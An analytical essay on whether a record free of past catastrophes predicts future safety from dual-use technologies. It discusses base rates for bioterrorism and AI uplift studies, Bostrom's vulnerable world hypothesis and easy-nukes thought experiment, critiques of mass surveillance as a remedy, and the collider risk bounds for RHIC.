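# Could widely available technologies enable catastrophic weapons? What a safe past does and does not predict

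## The question and the argument from past safety

The argument from past safety is that because nobody has used a given technology to cause a catastrophe so far, probably nobody will. People often make this argument about biotechnology, nuclear physics and, more recently, artificial intelligence, usually in reply to a warning. Judging it takes some knowledge of statistics, the history of terrorism and philosophy, and well-informed people disagree about how much it proves.

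Knowledge and tools that once belonged to states have spread widely, yet no terrorist cell, cult or lone attacker has killed even a hundred thousand people. The first draft of the human genome took an international project with a $3 billion budget, and twenty years later sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000, the astronomer Martin Rees recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article written with Pinker, a psychologist. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). But the September 11 attacks, the deadliest terrorist attacks on record, killed about 3,000 people. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) notes that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the American letter attacks of 2001, killed five. Fear of terrorists with weapons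 of mass destruction helped take the United States to war in Iraq, but in the years after 2001 terrorists only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, according to Hummel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). David Manheim, who runs a research group on large-scale risks, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it".

Written out in full, the argument from past safety has four steps:

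1. Dangerous technologies have long been widely available.
2. Nobody has caused a catastrophe with them.
3. The future will resemble the past in the respects that matter.
4. So the risk is low.

People rarely write out the argument from past safety in full. Pinker's version is that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it", which skips from the second step to the fourth. He begins to supply the missing part by adding that few people want senseless destruction and that fewer still have the skill for it. Most of the serious disagreement is about that part.

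### Terms for thinking about rare events

A yearly probability is the chance that an event happens within a given year. Even a small yearly probability becomes a substantial risk over many decades. An event with a 0.3 per cent chance each year has roughly a one-in-five chance of happening between 2022 and 2100.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, per year or some other unit. The main difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable.

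Exposure is the number of real opportunities for the catastrophe in a record. One way to measure it is to multiply the number of years by the number of capable actors, meaning people, groups or states that could carry out a catastrophic attack from start to finish if they chose to. Ten years with a thousand capable actors gives 10,000 actor-years of exposure, while a century with no capable actors gives zero.

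Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, in proportion to how much more likely. Fifty years without a catastrophe are about twelve times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent than if it is 5 per cent, but only about 1.6 times as likely than if it is 1 per cent. A safe record of that length is therefore strong evidence against the 5 per cent figure but very weak evidence against the 1 per cent one.

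### How many people could do it

The first step of the argument is that dangerous technologies have long been widely available. Supporting this claim requires a count of capable actors, and the spread of textbooks and equipment is a poor substitute. The physics of nuclear weapons, for example, has been public for decades, but Nick Bostrom (2019) notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that only nine states have the weapons and that, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. In all that time, almost no terrorists could have built a bomb themselves, so the absence of nuclear terrorism of this kind reflects how hard the bomb is to make.

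Biology looks different, because the equipment is small and has ordinary uses. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 89,000 people already have the skills to engineer a virus. The 90 per cent range runs from 23,000 to 405,000, so the number of people with these skills is uncertain by a factor of more than seventeen. Someone with the laboratory skills would still have to plan and carry out the rest of an attack without getting caught.

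Experiments can help too. In a trial that Transformer describes, 153 novices attempted a set of ordinary laboratory tasks, some with an AI model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group finished the three core tasks. The low completion rate is evidence against the idea that almost anybody could do this sort of work, at least at the time. After seeing the results, most of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

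The safe record is much better evidence of restraint if a great many people have been able to cause a catastrophe than if only a few have. If only a few have, the record is easy to explain, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if many could. The argument from past safety is therefore strongest if its first step is true in its strong form, which is the form with the least support.

### Where catastrophe begins

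The second step is that nobody has caused a catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and there is no agreed threshold.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, set the threshold for a human-caused epidemic at more than 100,000 deaths, and the median expert put the yearly probability of one at 0.3 per cent. Rees, in a public bet that Pinker later took up, set the threshold at one million casualties from a single event. Under the terms of the bet, casualties ideally include people who need hospital treatment as well as the dead, so an event could qualify with far fewer than a million deaths. Bostrom's threshold is much higher. He defines the devastation of civilization as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population,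 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Fifteen per cent of humanity is now about 1.2 billion people, roughly 12,000 times the number in the expert survey. By Bostrom's estimate, that share is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The economic half of the definition is just as far outside experience. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of that loss was recovered within a few years.

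Other writers set different thresholds for catastrophe. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017), a sceptical article about predictions of bioterrorism, uses 10 per cent of the world's population. It notes that an attack killing a million people would be by far the worst terrorist attack ever, yet would still fall about three orders of magnitude short. Lawmakers can set the threshold very low. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

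So whether the past counts as safe depends on the death threshold. Terrorist attacks have killed at least 50 people many times. The September 11 attacks killed more than 1,000, but no small group has killed that many with a biological weapon, although states have. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament usually started from a base rate above zero for state attacks causing at least 1,000 deaths, because Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War. For 100,000 deaths, there was no suspected case to start from.

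States and small groups also have different records. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed more than 100,000 people, so when all weapons are counted, only small groups have a clean record at the survey's threshold.

Setting a higher threshold for catastrophe makes it easier to say that none has happened, but it also makes that record weaker evidence of safety. Neither world war reached Bostrom's threshold, yet the first half of the twentieth century was not a safe time.

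*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* argues that the gap between thresholds is itself a protection, because a serious attack short of the 10 per cent line would prompt such heavy regulation and surveillance that a second, worse attack would become much less likely. A true catastrophe could then happen only if the means to cause it developed before any major lesser attack took place, which the article calls "possible, but not very likely". This seems right for weapons whose damage grows with the effort behind them, since weaker versions would probably come first. The argument is less convincing for a contagious disease, because the first successful attack could also be the worst.

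Even with a fixed threshold, the record has gaps. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted biological attacks in 1993 that failed so completely that the police learned of them only after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway two years later. Other failed attacks may remain undiscovered. The tournament forecasters also disagreed about whether to count attempted attacks, suspected attacks and near misses. Most counted only confirmed events that met the full definition, and so got a base rate of zero for most of the questions about biological weapons.

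Covid-19 is a bigger gap in the argument from past safety. If it came from a laboratory accident, then people have already caused a catastrophe with biotechnology on the scale of a million deaths. When Rees and Pinker wrote in 2021, most experts thought a natural origin was more likely, but the two men thought the question open enough to leave their bet unsettled. A defender of the argument can fairly restrict it to deliberate attacks, but then its conclusion must also be restricted to deliberate attacks.

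### Whether the future will resemble the past

The third step of the argument is the most open to attack. The claim is only that whatever has prevented catastrophe so far will continue to do so, but supporting that claim requires knowing what it was.

A toy example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* shows how a good record can mislead here. A doctor warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug, but the patient takes it anyway and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps warning, the doctor will be wrong every time until a dose does harm. The good results are evidence about the doses already taken, and they would predict the next result much better if the patient had repeated the same dose each time.

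The writer Kevin Kelly thinks dangerous technology is more like a constant dose than a rising one. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, he proposes that the power of an individual to kill "has not increased over time". He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and found nothing that raised the number above the hundreds, which people could already reach with fire, with poison or by sinking a ship. Even the September 11 attacks killed only about 150 people per hijacker. Kelly expects this to last because more powerful technology takes more people to build and run, and the more people a plan needs, the more resistance it meets. He says he did not research the numbers properly, and asks readers for counterexamples.

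*Memetic Judo #1* describes the same history as an upward trend. A sword does more damage than a club, gunpowder does more than a sword, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities, so by induction the "blast radius" of technology should one day cover the whole Earth. Both readings can be true because Kelly's number measures the harm one person can do alone, while the blast radius measures the harm the most powerful technology can do, whoever uses it. The argument from past safety is in doubt if the two converge, meaning that the most destructive technologies no longer require an organization.

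*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* expects this in biology, as the knowledge, talent and resources needed to engineer a pandemic keep falling. It adds that terrorists have mostly used violence for political ends, while someone who thought the planet would be better off without people would have no interest in a small attack. Such a person would not appear in the record of past attacks until a large one became feasible. If that is right, the small number of past attacks tells us about political terrorists rather than people with this motive.

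Settling the matter mostly requires evidence about why attacks have been rare. If lack of knowledge is what has stopped people, then anything that spreads knowledge, including AI, weakens the third step. If few people want to carry out such attacks, or if plots tend to fail because of problems with organization and secrecy, the past record should be a better guide to the future. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to say whether knowledge or something else is the barrier. Current evidence on AI is mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. It also reports that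 government testers found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled with a design task from start to finish.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the probability of a catastrophe is low. Rees compares the situation to finance, where a sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. In such fields, rare and extreme events account for most of the expected harm, so a risk that is low in any one year can still be the greatest concern.

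### One technology, or technology as a whole

People who appeal to past safety may mean the record of one technology or the record of all technology, and they switch between the two without saying so. The two records support different conclusions.

A technology's own safety record is direct evidence about that technology, but it is often short. The best record available is that of our own species. *Exaggerating the risks* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a natural extinction risk above 0.1 per cent per century does not fit with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. That argument rests on thousands of centuries of survival, whereas made-to-order genes have existed for only a few decades, during which their price, quality and number of users all changed.

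The record of technology as a whole is much longer. *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* sets out the sceptic's case that a catastrophe which ended humanity would break a trend of 12,000 years, during which people have feared many inventions and humanity has survived. *AI risk and survivorship bias* objects that sceptics usually list inventions that people feared needlessly and leave out those that people rightly feared and gave up, such as passenger airships or food additives that turned out to cause cancer. The objection is sound, but airships and additives never threatened civilization, so including them does not change the record for catastrophes on that scale.

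The stakes raise a separate difficulty. Astral Codex Ten grants that technology is "a great bet", but argues that one should never stake everything on one bet, however good the odds. A long run of inventions that did more good than harm is a reason to keep inventing when society can survive the failures, but it doesn't necessarily support pursuing an invention whose failure nobody would recover from.

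In the best-known picture of this second kind of record, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, his name for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. "We have just been lucky," he writes, rather than careful or wise. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance change radically. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

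In this picture, the fact that every ball drawn so far has been safe is some evidence that black balls are rare. The strength of this evidence depends on whether later draws come from the same mix as earlier ones, which is the third step of the argument. We can also ask how a particular draw might have gone differently. Bostrom does this for nuclear fission with "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common household materials.

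## The easy nukes thought experiment

Bostrom's story begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading authority on nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs materials that are extremely hard to produce. Bostrom changes only this fact. In his version, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and Szilard is the first to realize it. The device is fictional and would not work.

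### From the discovery to the ruins

Szilard sees at once that he has to keep the discovery secret. Other physicists will probably have the same idea, so he needs to persuade them not to publish anything that leads towards it. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. As physics advances, an idea that took a genius in 1933 soon comes within reach of any inventive science student.

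As in real history, Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt. The real American government responded by building the bomb, but the fictional one tries to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, without being able to tell the public exactly why. If the ban succeeds, universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger could be. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the secret on principle. Government staff let things slip, spies carry the idea abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

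Any one of these leaks may be unlikely, but one is enough. If 500 people know a secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them keep it is less than 1 per cent. The history of real nuclear secrets supports this. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, and would have needed only another year or two without its spies. In the late 1970s an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the writer believed that secrecy protected the people who made such weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses a 1955 essay on the dangers of technology by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that attempts to keep science secret worked for perhaps half a decade.

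The government could try to remove the materials instead, but no modern society can give up metal. The police could confiscate window panes and batteries, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries first. The public would probably not accept any of this until nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. By then, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people who just wanted to see what would happen would be destroying more cities.

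Bostrom describes two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, governments stay in power. People abandon the cities, fallout ruins many places, and nobody uses electricity or glass. The authorities use paid informants, home raids and constant monitoring to find people with forbidden materials, and execute them on the spot. In the pessimistic ending, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken to make any more. Survivors would still pass the knowledge on, or later physicists would rediscover it, so people could make the weapons again as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate current.

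The part of the thought experiment about violence has less evidence behind it than the part about secrecy. It depends on how many people would use such a weapon, which nobody has tested. Bostrom's closest comparison is with malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, while others seem to be motivated by politics or curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to attack a computer.

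### The urn and the hypothesis

The glass-and-battery bomb is an example of a black ball, whereas real nuclear fission was a grey one. The bomb's discovery can't be reversed, since people can draw balls from the urn but can't put them back. Bostrom's definition of a black ball covers only technologies that ruin the civilization that invents them, so it excludes the European ships and weapons that destroyed societies in the Americas and Australia.

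The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised a similar worry long before Bostrom's urn. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can go on existing or must inevitably destroy itself. LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis* treats the speech as an early version of Bostrom's idea, though Russell was thinking of war between states and did not define his terms.

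Bostrom's version is more exact. In the vulnerable world hypothesis, advancing technology eventually makes devastation extremely likely if the world stays too close to what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
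2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security is at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The first feature is a matter of degree. Well-run states forbid murder and punish most murderers, yet murders still happen. Society can survive that failure rate because each murderer usually kills one person or a few, but it could not if each murderer could destroy a city.

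The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because civilization might leave the semi-anarchic default condition in time. Vulnerabilities can also end, as the one in the story would if somebody invented an affordable defence against nuclear explosions or if society lost the ability to make the bombs. If neither happened, the world would stay vulnerable permanently.

### Ease and destructiveness

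Easy nukes are Bostrom's main example of what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to use it to devastate civilization. Bostrom tests the definition on three variants of the thought experiment.

| Variant | What an attack takes | What one attack does | Type-1 vulnerability? |
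|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One person with no particular ability, working for an afternoon | Sets off a portable thermonuclear bomb | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Sets off one bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Kills billions | Yes |

The last two take the same effort and differ only in the damage per attack. With moderately easy nukes, a well-funded terrorist group would be much more dangerous than it is now, but most cities would probably survive. A single successful team would be enough to cause a catastrophe with moderately easy bio-doom, and Bostrom thinks one would probably succeed within a few years. As evidence that somebody would try, he cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

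The less damage each attack does, the easier attacks have to be for civilization to be in danger. Even in the original story, no single attacker could bring civilization down, since building hundreds of bombs and getting them to hundreds of cities unnoticed would be a huge undertaking. But hundreds of separate attackers could do it by destroying one city each. Large conspiracies often fail because members quarrel, lose interest or talk to the police, but these attackers would not need to conspire or even know about each other.

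Even a tiny "apocalyptic residual", the people who would carry out such an attack and could not be deterred, is enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million. One in a million is about 8,000 people today, and the attackers in the story need to succeed only a few hundred times. Bostrom also expects the first attack to make the idea familiar everywhere, so that more people consider it. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, there would still be about 800 such people.

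Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between half the residual and all of it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30), so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, the number falls in that range in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases. This result depends on spreading the probability evenly. If most of the likely technologies needed about as many attackers as the residual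 contains, halving it would help far more.

Bostrom's other types of vulnerability don't involve the apocalyptic residual:

- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology has a hidden flaw, and well-meaning people devastate civilization by accident, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so, for example because whoever attacks first wins.
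- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilization.

A civilization could also fail without drawing a black ball. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that certain kinds of complexity make a society fragile enough for ordinary failures to combine into a collapse.

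### What luck means here

"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes. The luck was relative to what people knew at the time, since the laws of physics themselves were not a matter of chance. In 1933 nobody could have said whether a nuclear bomb would need a vast industrial project or a few household objects, and the research went ahead anyway. Once governments knew more, they raced to build the weapon, and many scientists continued working on it after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for it. None of this would have protected the world if the bomb had been easy to make.

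Physics happens to make nuclear bombs hard to build, which has helped keep them from terrorists. That difficulty is specific to nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from it how hard the next dangerous invention will be to use. Good laws, police work and widespread decency may have helped too, but the nuclear record can't show that they would have been enough if bombs had been easy to build.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) says he now thinks that whether cheap routes to catastrophe exist depends partly on accidents of history. He used to think that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology settled the question. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on what people's immune systems have been exposed to before. Fire is also much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant buildings than in one without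 them. People therefore created some of our safety and can create more, which makes the picture a little less bleak than Bostrom's.

The thought experiment can show that the world would have coped badly with an easily made nuclear weapon, but it is not evidence that a black ball exists, and it doesn't provide a probability that one does. The real bomb turned out to be hard to make. Bostrom's refusal to rule the hypothesis out is still reasonable, because it requires only one black ball among all the technologies that people might ever invent, and nobody has surveyed more than a small part of them. But that breadth also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, so the fact that nobody has refuted it should not count as support.

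Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because even the invention of a cheap device that wiped out humanity would not prove that the disaster had been close to inevitable. He thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, none of which would have been easy to foresee. He also imagines a planet whose inhabitants live beside such a danger without suspecting it.

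### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen named the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. His rough version is that we are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic.

Instead of simply negating Bostrom's hypothesis, Nielsen deliberately chose one that people might find interesting in its own right, with a range of positions between the two. For example, if there were a 40 per cent chance of people ever reaching capabilities that made the end of civilization nearly inevitable, and technology otherwise stayed safe, the world would be neither vulnerable in Bostrom's sense nor friendly in Nielsen's. Their thresholds also differ, since Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity, while Nielsen refers to the end of civilization. Both hypotheses could therefore be true if some future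 technology made it almost certain that a fifth of humanity would die, but civilization later recovered.

Nielsen says that for most of his life he assumed the world was friendly, and that this made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult. He thinks the science of the last hundred years should make people reconsider. He sees the basic disagreement as being about whether there are "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways to cause immense destruction. He expected to meet people who believed such recipes were possible and people who did not, but he also met a third group who would rather not discuss the question and who in effect accept the friendly view without arguing for it. The argument from past safety is one of the few they could offer.

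### Are the draws blind?

Inventors choose what to work on, usually with some idea of what it could do, so drawing from an urn is a poor description of invention. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats technological change as essentially random and then looks for ways to control the results. Ćirković proposes instead to map which technologies lead to which, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers can identify the black balls and avoid drawing them.

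Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or that elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one brings others along. This allows what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Von Neumann doubted even this. In a passage quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, he argues that the parts of technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, only stopping all progress would stop the dangerous parts.

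Mapping has a further problem, already present in Szilard's dilemma. A map good enough to show that glass, metal and a battery make a bomb would give away the secret. Mapping works better for dangers that people can recognize without knowing the details, such as whole fields of weapons research, than for a surprising shortcut that becomes dangerous as soon as anybody understands it.

The urn also makes disaster look inevitable, which it need not be. If every draw had the same chance of being black, however small, enough draws would make a black ball practically certain. But some inventions protect against others, so the chance can change. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of very rapid technological progress will significantly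 raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for many years, but adds that technology can also protect against such risks.

Protective inventions weaken the argument that disaster must come eventually, but they may arrive too late. A vaccine has to reach most people before it can protect a population, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. But far more people want protection than want destruction, and they have far more money. The balance between protection and attack probably differs from one technology to another, so it is hard to generalize.

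### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in 2018, in a post on Overcoming Bias titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were then warning that guns, germs, computer hacking and other technologies were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson was sceptical, and had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted Kevin Kelly's claim about the power of individuals. Hanson also quoted a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a standard index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

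A safe past is good evidence against a gradual slide into vulnerability, and people who claim to see one should have to support the claim with data. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery of the kind Bostrom calls a black ball. In his story, a chart of the damage small groups could do would have looked normal until the walk on which Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Hanson also objects to basing policy on unlikely, extreme scenarios. Lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law", because a rule designed for an extreme case often works badly in ordinary ones. Hanson suggests that policy might go wrong in the same way, particularly since some extreme scenarios favour more government and others favour less. He also criticises Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government on the grounds that they are well known. If a writer looks for unfamiliar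 benefits of world governance, Hanson argues, somebody should look just as hard for unfamiliar dangers.

### Remedies that could be dangerous

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and he thinks two of them can do only a little. Stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, and changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. The other two are extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. Type-1 vulnerabilities mainly call for policing, but governance also matters if one state's refusal to police its citizens could endanger everyone else.

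To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software scans the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He presents the system as an illustration of how far policing might have to go, though many readers have taken it as a proposal.

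The case against these remedies is strong even for somebody who cares only about preventing catastrophe. Governments have killed their own citizens in enormous numbers, and a world government would have no rivals to restrain it and no foreign country where its victims could take refuge. It would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and to hold back inventions, even protective ones, that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself. And a government that can solve a problem may still not solve it. For example, many states pay for subsidies that harm their own populations because a few well-organized groups benefit.

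Ćirković adds that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, and he calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. More surveillance could then produce more radicals, who would seem to justify still more surveillance. His example is fictional, so it illustrates the idea without showing how large the effect would be. Still, it exposes a gap, because Bostrom says little about where the residual comes from.

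Bostrom's defence is that he claims only a pro tanto reason for these measures, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He thinks this reason is stronger the more likely it is that the world is vulnerable. He also mentions several of the dangers himself, including the possibility that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. This defence works against critics who treat him as an advocate of world government, but it is weaker against those who think such a government would cause more catastrophes than it prevented. If they are right, even someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would have a reason to oppose it. Objections to the measures do not affect the thought experiment itself, because a problem can be real even if every proposed solution is bad.

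Nielsen is wary of the Panopticon but asks whether anyone could design surveillance that protects both liberty and safety. He points out that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, and takes this as a sign that they could be much better. Bostrom suggests that a system might be designed to operate only with permission from several independent parties, and to reveal only what a particular decision requires. Neither shows that such safeguards would withstand a government determined to remove them.

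The hardest practical question is when to act. Such a surveillance system would take many years to build, but a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk. More modest steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better disease monitoring, are easier to justify because they would be useful even if no black ball exists. The case for going much further depends on how likely it is that an easy route to mass destruction exists and would go unnoticed until too late.

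## Whether an easy route to mass destruction could exist unnoticed

A common reply to the idea of easy nukes is that if mass destruction could be that easy, it would have happened already. Lightning, volcanoes and meteorites have been heating, crushing and mixing the Earth's materials for billions of years, and people have been experimenting with them for thousands of years. This argument can be very strong or almost worthless, depending on whether past events really tested the dangerous thing under conditions close to the ones people are about to create.

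### Colliders and the Moon

The reply works best in particle physics. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth, so the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues published the committee's answer as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

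One fear was that a violent enough collision could tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. In 1983 Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had estimated that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, had caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions close enough for the effects to have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If 10⁴⁷ collisions have done no harm, the chance that RHIC's would is at most about 2 in 10³⁶.

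The physicists spent more time on "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet. Theory gave several reasons to think this would not happen. One was that strangelets would be cold and dense, which makes them very unlikely to form in extremely hot collisions. The committee also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and over about five billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron in its surface some 10²⁸ times. If those collisions had produced a single dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, it would have been enough to convert the Moon.

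The lunar collisions differ from RHIC's, however. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it produced would move at high speed and probably break up before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by discounting the lunar collisions by a factor of a million. They then worked out what the Moon's survival implies under increasingly strict definitions of a similar collision.

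| Lunar collisions that count as similar | Number after the discount | Highest chance of catastrophe over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy than RHIC's | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

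Each limit is RHIC's planned number of collisions divided by the number on the Moon. In the last row the two numbers are equal, so the Moon's survival is almost no evidence that RHIC is safe. The committee took the first row most seriously because it expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies, a judgement about physics that the Moon's survival cannot confirm.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how people were using these figures. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he described several ways in which a real danger could have escaped the limits, but accepted that these left the theoretical case for safety untouched. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) considers how much reassurance the limits would give if they were the only evidence. They are upper bounds, so the true risk may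 well be zero, but anyone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to accept a risk that high. In a world of six billion people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth amounts to 60,000 expected deaths. A second team had derived a bound of 2 in 100 million from the rate at which stars explode, and called it "safe and stringent". That bound still allows for 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

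The committee had claimed more in its first draft, where it put its weaker bounds at about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 and said they left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, it withdrew the phrase and based its argument on theory instead.

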